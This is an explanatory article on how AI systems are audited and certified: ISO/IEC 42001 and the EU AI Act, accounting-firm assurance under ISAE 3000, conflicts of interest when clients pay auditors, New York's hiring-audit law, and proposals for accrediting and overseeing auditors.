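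An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, though some companies hope it will. The AIQI Consortium explains that the act applies to individual AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's practices. The act classes emergency triage software as high-risk, so the vendor must have a quality management system and meet requirements for that product on accuracy, data and human oversight, among other things. The older standard that ISO/IEC 42006 supplements states that a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

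If the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal as supporting the AI Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give that presumption, and European standards bodies have been writing a separate standard for the act's quality management requirement.

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The triage vendor can use the extra time to build a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Much of that work on risk, documentation and responsibilities should help with the act, but the vendor will still have to show that the software itself complies.

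### What the accounting firms sell

An accounting firm could do several jobs for the triage vendor. As an adviser, it could design the vendor's testing procedure. In a readiness review, it could compare the procedure with a standard and list the gaps to close before the audit. In a formal assurance engagement, it would gather evidence about a claim the vendor has made and sign a conclusion for other people to read. Only the signed conclusion gives the hospital manager an outside professional's opinion to rely on. A readiness review is useful to the vendor, but the vendor can ignore its results.

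All of the Big Four are in this market. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing new AI assurance services, and PwC and EY have since launched theirs. To find out which job a firm has done for a client, the hospital manager can ask for the signed report and check which professional standard it names, because the word "assurance" in a brochure does not settle this.

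Vendors may also show her a SOC 2 report, which is common among American cloud companies. In it, an accounting firm gives its formal conclusion about security, privacy and similar matters. Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no specific requirements for governing AI, although a client can ask the accountants to include some controls over it.

### An engagement under ISAE 3000

Outside the United States, accountants usually do this work under ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. American accountants have equivalent standards.

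Suppose the triage vendor released 40 updates last year. It states that it tested each one on men, women and four age groups before release, and that it released none that missed more than 2% of emergencies in any group. Before accepting the job, the accounting firm needs to be independent of the vendor, have people who understand the tests and expect to get the evidence. It also needs suitable criteria, so the vendor has to define a "missed emergency" precisely enough for two competent people to count the same cases.

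The firm then considers where the statement is most likely to be wrong and how large an error would have to be to matter to a hospital. It collects evidence, asks the vendor's managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed everything relevant, and reports its conclusion. The amount of evidence it needs depends on the level of assurance.

For limited assurance, the accountants might interview the person in charge of releases, read the testing procedure and compare the list of updates with the list of test reports. If they find nothing wrong, they conclude that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the statement is materially wrong. They would investigate further if something looked suspicious, but they do not set out to test everything they could.

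For reasonable assurance, which is the higher level despite its name, auditors might also check the vendor's servers for updates missing from the list and use the original data to recalculate the error rates for a sample of updates. They can then say directly that, in their opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. This costs more and is still not a guarantee. A hurried reader could easily think the conclusions from the two levels of assurance mean the same thing.

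An engagement like this could answer the hospital manager's question better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the claim is about errors in the product. But the vendor chooses the claim, and could instead ask for assurance that it has an ethics committee that meets every quarter. The accountants' conclusion could then be sound without helping her, so she should check what the claim covers before considering which firm signed the report.

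### Can accountants do this?

The firms have a reasonable case. They have long experience of testing controls, sampling records and deciding how much evidence is enough. They have offices wherever a large client does business, and can put lawyers, data scientists and security specialists on one team. They also work under professional rules on ethics, quality and documentation, which many AI consultancies do not. If a conclusion proves careless, a regulator or court can ask to see the working papers.

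Experience with company accounts does not make someone good at judging a model, though, and Deloitte has recently had trouble with the much simpler task of citing sources correctly. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the firm would refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 for an "assurance review" of a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, had found that the report cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

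The next month The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland, reported false citations in a healthcare staffing plan that the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to write. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI for a small number of the citations.

Neither report was a signed conclusion under ISAE 3000, which has stricter rules on evidence and review, and two bad reports don't show much about the average quality of a firm that produces thousands. But checking that a source exists is one of the easiest tests of evidence, and in both cases outsiders did it after publication. A client about to pay one of these firms to assess its AI could fairly ask whether the firm will use AI in the work and who will check the AI's output.

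## Judging the auditor: pay, independence and accreditation

The triage vendor normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and has a large say in what the auditor examines. If the findings are embarrassing, the vendor may be able to keep the report private, and it can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

### The client pays

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that little stops an auditor from winning business by making its audits easy to pass. Clients can look for the auditor most likely to approve of them, which accountants call opinion shopping. This puts firms at a commercial disadvantage if their rules on independence are stricter than the law requires. Lam, Davidovic and their co-authors all worked for BABL AI, an American company that sells audits of hiring software. They would gain from rules that held back less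 careful competitors, but they also know the market from working in it.

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit-washing" for a company's use of a weak or narrow audit to claim credit for good conduct that the audit does not show. This can happen even when the auditor is honest. American regulators often require a company that has broken privacy rules to hire an outside assessor. Google submitted one such assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times in the same period. These assessments compare a company with its own goals, so it can do well on them and still break the law.

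In *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, AlgorithmWatch asked Cathy O'Neil whether private-sector regulation, such as labelling, could make algorithms more accountable. She replied that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, while the worst ones came from companies "who would never hire me to audit them". Even if every voluntary audit were honest, the results would therefore make the industry look better than it is. O'Neil had urged large employers to have their hiring algorithms audited, but they did not believe anyone would hold them responsible if something went wrong. At the time of the interview, only one of her firm's audits was meant for the public, and the contract did not oblige the client, Rentlogic, to release it.

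An independent auditor can also write a harsh report that changes little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all, and nobody could compel it to adopt them. Goodman and Trehu accept that these auditors were independent, but found that the audit lacked an agreed standard and any consequence for failing to meet it.

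### The HireVue audit

HireVue, which sells software that employers use to interview and test job applicants, hired O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit part of that software. ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants and asked stakeholders what worried them. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

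Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected in Fast Company that it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had examined only one use of the software. It had not examined the analysis of applicants' faces, which HireVue was abandoning, or the predictions of job performance, and these had drawn much of the criticism. The German Marshall Fund noted that anyone who wanted to read the report on HireVue's website first had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

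The narrow scope is defensible, since ORCAA believes an audit makes sense only for a particular use. Problems arose when the client summarised the audit for everyone else and restricted what readers of the original could say about it. An auditor could reduce this risk by insisting on a contract that lets it publish the scope and correct misleading claims. But O'Neil admitted in the AlgorithmWatch interview that ORCAA had "very little leverage on such matters".

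### An experiment with pollution audits

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had to submit environmental audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the researchers had the pollution measured again, the true figure was 59%.

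The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. Under these arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

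Because the researchers made these changes together, the trial does not show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than ethics, because a second technician can measure the same chimney again. A second auditor cannot attend last year's ethics committee meeting. For the triage software, the closest equivalent would be to recalculate its error rates from the original patient records. Still, the original auditors in Gujarat misreported a physical quantity even though someone could measure it again, and auditors of vaguer matters have more room to please the client.

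### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must publish a summary of the audit that includes the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, but the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

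At first, few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software is not covered. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers also suggested that lawyers might advise employers that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. In interviews from the same period, auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed.

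Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. In December 2025, the State Comptroller reported at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

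The department blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before anyone complained, or to investigate all of those the Comptroller had found. Since then the city has given the department a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to prepare by listing their automated hiring tools, but only actual cases would show that the department now checks bias audits properly.

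Better enforcement would not fix all of the audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits from 44 reports by 11 auditors. It found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. The law allows this when there are too few records. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which shows nothing about how the software treats people.

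Missing information was a more common weakness, with the race or sex of some applicants unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 45 of 100 women (45%), and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 50, the impact ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

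Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, the usual warning level. That figure assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough to make a published "pass" doubtful. One auditor issued passes even when it did not know which group most applicants belonged to. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though clients with failing tools may have chosen not to publish the results.

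The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and many kinds of job. A company could publish an audit with little or no information about its own applicants, or an average that hides a problem in one job. Hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study covered by Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

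Weak audits and weak enforcement therefore need partly different remedies. An active regulator could find employers who publish nothing and reject auditors who lack independence, one of the issues among the Comptroller's 17. But if an auditor uses poor data and still complies with the law, the city may have to change the law.

### Who accredits the auditors

Firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 now have agreed standards to meet. In 2022, Goodman and Trehu could still fairly write that there were no clear or agreed standards for firms that audited algorithms.

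By the end of 2024, ANAB, the American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman to certify companies to the standard. Certification bodies had only general rules to follow until July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 added rules specific to AI. UKAS, ANAB's British counterpart, began a pilot with six applicants in 2024. During the pilot, UKAS assessors watched auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to finishing and 12 more had started.

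BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first certification body that UKAS accredited for this work, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had also accredited it. UKAS has since accredited LRQA and ISOQAR, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. UKAS has finished the pilot and still accepts applications. Accredited credentials for individual auditors also became available in 2026. They show that an auditor has met the credential's requirements, which is useful to know, but they show little about how carefully she audited a particular vendor.

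BSI's announcement, published by the Association for Advancing Automation as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, repeated its warning about a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. The warning was reasonable, but BSI has a commercial interest in accreditation and was also advertising its advantage over those auditors.

### What the rules require of auditors

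Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs four years of experience in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training. During a transition period, experience of information-security audits can qualify someone to lead an audit team, since few people have led AI audits.

Under NABCB's checklist, every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the team can divide up the technical knowledge of the client's work. For the triage vendor, one auditor might understand medical prediction while another knows how to audit management systems. Together they must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to faults in the management system. The people who review the report and decide on the certificate need similar knowledge.

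The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". If a related company advised a client, the certification body usually waits at least two years before certifying that client, as a safeguard. It must also check whether its sources of income put pressure on its judgement, and have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover.

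A certification body under ISO/IEC 42006 may still check whether a client is ready for an audit, provided that it does not recommend solutions. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In a case study for the British government, BABL AI says it asks prospective clients about their testing before an audit and gives guidance to those who need more preparation. That could mean telling a client which documents are missing, or helping it decide how to test for bias, which the standard would not allow a certification body to do.

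These rules are probably enough for an auditor to judge whether the triage vendor follows its own procedures, but they are a weak guarantee that she would notice a flaw in how the vendor measures missed emergencies. Twenty-four hours is three working days, and a year of work on chatbots would not teach her much about medical data. The hospital manager can ask which member of the team understood this kind of software, and how many AI audits the team leader had done.

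Accreditation also leaves the basic incentive in place, because the vendor still chooses and pays the certification body. However, a careless body now risks losing its accreditation. UKAS, in turn, charges the bodies it assesses. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" for this kind of chain, in which people who no longer trust the company must decide whether to trust its auditor, and then whoever audits the auditor. Dishonest clients remain a problem at every level. BABL AI admits that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

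### Oversight of the other schemes

Oversight looks weaker elsewhere. ForHumanity's plan depends on governments approving its criteria and having auditors vetted. Meanwhile, the charity certifies individual auditors itself, and BABL AI advertises that its staff have this certification. A buyer who sees a ForHumanity certificate should ask which government approved the scheme and who accredited the certification body. Without that approval and accreditation, the safeguards are ForHumanity's own.

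In CertifAIEd, IEEE writes the criteria, authorises the assessors and runs the registry. A separate certifier reviews each case, which is a useful check on the assessor, but the certifier also works under IEEE's authority. Under ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations do these jobs.

ORCAA issues no certificate, so an accreditation body has nothing comparable to recognise. Its clients rely on its reputation and on its methods, where they can read them. New York's law defines who counts as independent but has no licensing system for auditors of hiring tools.

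The Big Four accounting firms have the most outside supervision of these four, though most of it concerns other work. American regulators inspect their audits of listed companies' accounts, but those inspections would not normally cover a report on a private vendor's triage software. Professional bodies can discipline accountants who sign careless assurance reports. Neither the regulators nor the professional bodies test whether the firm's staff understand the model. If an accounting firm issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, as PwC Canada now offers to do, the hospital manager can check its accreditation for that work as she would any other certification body's.

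### Remedies and their costs

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a national board to oversee AI auditors. Congress set a precedent in 2002, when it created such a board for accounting after the Enron scandal. A board for AI could accredit auditors, inspect a sample of their work and punish bad audits. It would need public money or a levy, legal powers, and standards specific enough to judge auditors by. Small audit firms might struggle to afford the paperwork, which would leave more of the market to accounting firms.

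*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, concerns the largest AI developers, but its remedies for conflicts of interest would apply to the triage vendor too. They include disclosure of what the client pays the auditor and cooling-off periods before people move between auditor and client. Disclosure costs little and would let the hospital manager see whether the auditor earned ten times as much from advising the vendor as from auditing it. But before it collapsed, Enron disclosed what it paid Arthur Andersen for auditing and for consulting, and investors did not react in time.

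Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback, because experts are scarce. In 2022 Goodman and Trehu cited an estimate by Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, that there were 10 to 20 reputable firms in the field. There are more auditors now, but someone who understands medical triage software has quite likely worked for a company that makes it. A two-year ban would keep her from doing the audits she is best qualified to do.

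The Gujarat trial supports a more radical change, in which someone other than the client chooses the auditor. A regulator could collect fees from vendors, assign auditors and pay for a second team to repeat some of the work. It would have to match auditors to specialised products, protect trade secrets and set fees high enough for a proper audit. The regulator might choose badly or come under pressure from the industry. A vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up a voluntary certificate, so the system would work best where the law requires an audit.

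Large customers could try a version of it without waiting for a law. Several hospitals that want triage software could choose one auditor together and require every vendor to pay into a common fund that pays the auditor. The vendors would probably raise their prices to cover this, and the hospitals would have to agree on what to test. But the auditor would have more reason to worry about disappointing the hospitals than about losing a vendor.
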